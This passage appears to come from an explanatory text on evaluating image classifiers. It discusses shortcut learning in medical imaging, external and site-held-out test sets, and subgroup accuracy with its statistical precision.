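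*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that when some training labels are wrong and the images contain many irrelevant features, models with higher held-out accuracy can be less accurate on images from other sources. It also proved, for a linear classifier, conditions under which the error on a new source must be large. A likely reason is that a classifier can fit a wrong label only by using features unrelated to the class. Memorising wrong labels in this way may do little harm on test images from the original source but cause errors on images where those features take different values.

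### What a score can be taken to measure

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats a benchmark score as a measurement that supports a broader conclusion only when combined with further assumptions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* lists the assumptions that different conclusions need, and the pneumonia network with an AUC of 0.931 shows how they build on one another:

- To conclude that the network would do equally well on more patients from the same two hospitals in the same proportions, one needs a large enough random sample that had no influence on the network. Zech and colleagues had this.
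- To conclude that it would do equally well at other hospitals, one needs evidence from other hospitals. The result from Indiana counts against this.
- To conclude that it detects pneumonia, one also needs the labels, patients and measure to represent that task. Much of the 0.931 came from recognising hospitals.
- To conclude that a hospital should use it, one needs a measure that reflects what the different mistakes cost. AUC does not distinguish between a missed case and a false alarm.

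The same paper finds that ImageNet scores do not support conclusions about error rates in image classification generally, because accuracy changes too much from one collection to the next and the choice of classes is peculiar. Of the 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds. Like Hardt, the paper concludes that rankings carry over to other collections of photographs much better than scores do. The tissue slides show that rankings may not carry over in medicine, where a network with a slightly higher held-out score may be far worse at another hospital.

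A network can also achieve a respectable score while using little of the information in an image. In their 2026 study of prostate tissue, Oh and colleagues reduced each infrared image to its average brightness at each of ten wavelengths, removing all spatial detail, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on new patients changed by less than half a percentage point, so the original network had gained almost nothing from the shapes in the tissue. When they did the same with ordinary colour images of the stained tissue, accuracy fell by more than 20 points. The infrared network's 76.4% accuracy would not have looked suspicious by itself. The researchers noticed the problem because networks trained on the colour images reached 83.9%, although the infrared images contain more information.

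### External test sets

The most direct remedy is to test the trained network on labelled images from a place that supplied none of its training images. Zech and colleagues did this and found that the gains in accuracy from recognising which hospital an image came from did not carry over to images from Indiana.

An external score can be hard to interpret. The Indiana test set had so few pneumonia cases that a fairly large drop in the score could have gone unnoticed. The hospitals also labelled their X-rays differently. At Mount Sinai, a program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser standard than at the other two. A network's score can therefore change between hospitals even if it detects pneumonia equally well at each. The score can also rise, for instance if the external collection contains only clear cases.

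An external test set will not expose a shortcut that also works on its images. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube already in place. A network that learns to detect tubes could score well at many hospitals. It would then miss newly arrived patients, who have no tube yet and most need a diagnosis.

Developers can remove some shortcuts when they collect the training images. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases, so that recognising the hospital does not reveal the diagnosis. In their experiments, changing the data affected performance much more than changing the network's design. They acknowledge that these measures won't prevent every shortcut.

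### Holding out whole sites

If a collection covers many sites, a developer can create a similar test without collecting new images by withholding all the images from some of the sites. This is a grouped split with the site as the group. A developer who wants to choose settings for use at new sites must also withhold other sites for validation. The camera-trap task in WILDS, for example, uses different cameras for training, validation and testing.

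The precision of the result depends mainly on the number of withheld sites. Beery and colleagues' 23,275 test pictures from new sites came from only nine cameras. If a network's accuracy varies between sites with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average over nine equally weighted sites has a standard error of 10 / √9, or 3.3 points, however many pictures each camera takes. The pneumonia study's training data came from two hospitals, so withholding one would leave only one for training and one for testing.

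The withheld sites also have to resemble the places where the network will be used. Testing on nine randomly chosen cameras from the American Southwest can show how well a network classifies images from another camera there, but not from one in the Serengeti.

### Scores by subgroup

A developer can also divide the test images into groups and report the accuracy for each. In the cow example, this gives 99% for grass and 40% for beaches, which exposes the problem. Anyone can then calculate the accuracy for a different mix of scenes. If a fraction b of the cows are on beaches, the network gets (99 − 59b)% of them right, or about 52% if b is 0.8.

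This calculation assumes that the two places differ only in how common each scene is. If the beaches in the new place are rockier or the cows are of another breed, the 40% may no longer apply.

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. In one example from the WILDS benchmark, a network was tested on satellite images taken later than those it was trained on. It classified 55.3% of the images from the Americas correctly but only 32.8% of those from Africa, for which it had far fewer training images.

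Scores on small groups of images are imprecise. To reduce the standard error for cows on beaches from 6.9 points to 2, the developer would need 600 photographs of them, which means collecting about 12,000 cow photographs at random. Searching specifically for beach scenes takes less work, but the photographs it finds may differ from those in a random sample.

D'Amour and colleagues compared ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions, which differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer. Accuracy varied more between networks on some skin types than on the whole test set. To see whether small samples could explain this, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured the variation again. For three of the four types tested, the original variation was consistent with chance. For the fourth, with 798 images, variation as large as they observed would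 occur by chance only about 3% of the time. With four independent tests, the probability of at least one such result by chance is about 11%, and the researchers describe the finding as exploratory.

Calculating subgroup scores also requires knowing which groups matter and recording them for every image. Skin type is an obvious choice for a dermatology program. At Mount Sinai, however, the researchers didn't know that the emergency department's X-ray machines stored pictures with black and white reversed until they looked through the images by hand.
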